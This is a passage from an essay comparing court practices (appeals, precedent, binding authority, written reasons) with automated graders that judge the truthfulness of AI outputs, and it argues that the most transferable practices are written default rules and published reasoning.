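Of these methods, appeals have the best evidence of making truth verdicts more accurate. The Tribunal also helped, but no more than repeated questioning. Canons and rewritten rules have made models more consistent, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. The negligence standard and the severity penalty are still proposals.

Courts also have goals that a grader may not share. They limit appeals partly so that people can get on with their lives, as after an adoption, and partly because hearings are expensive. Graders can reopen verdicts more freely. Developers need stable labels to compare scores over time, but they can get them by saving each version of the test, as *DeepFact* does.

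A low score on a test doesn't usually threaten free speech the way libel damages can. If regulators fined companies for low scores, as they might under a truthfulness standard, the argument for protecting speakers would be much stronger.

The biggest difference between courts and automated graders is authority. A court's decision binds the parties even if it is wrong, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that precedent sometimes makes judges follow decisions they disagree with. A grader's verdict isn't binding, so people have little reason to accept it beyond the evidence and the grader's record. Developers also often choose the grader that scores their own products, while a party in court can't choose its judge. Evans and colleagues warn against basing a truth-judging institution too closely on any one example, and suggest learning from Wikipedia and prediction markets as well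 as courts.

The most useful court practices don't depend on legal authority. Every grader has to handle unclear claims somehow, and a written default rule lets readers see how it did so. Giving reasons helps other people find mistakes, which they can then correct through review. Scientific journals also publish evidence and corrections, though they can't make readers agree.
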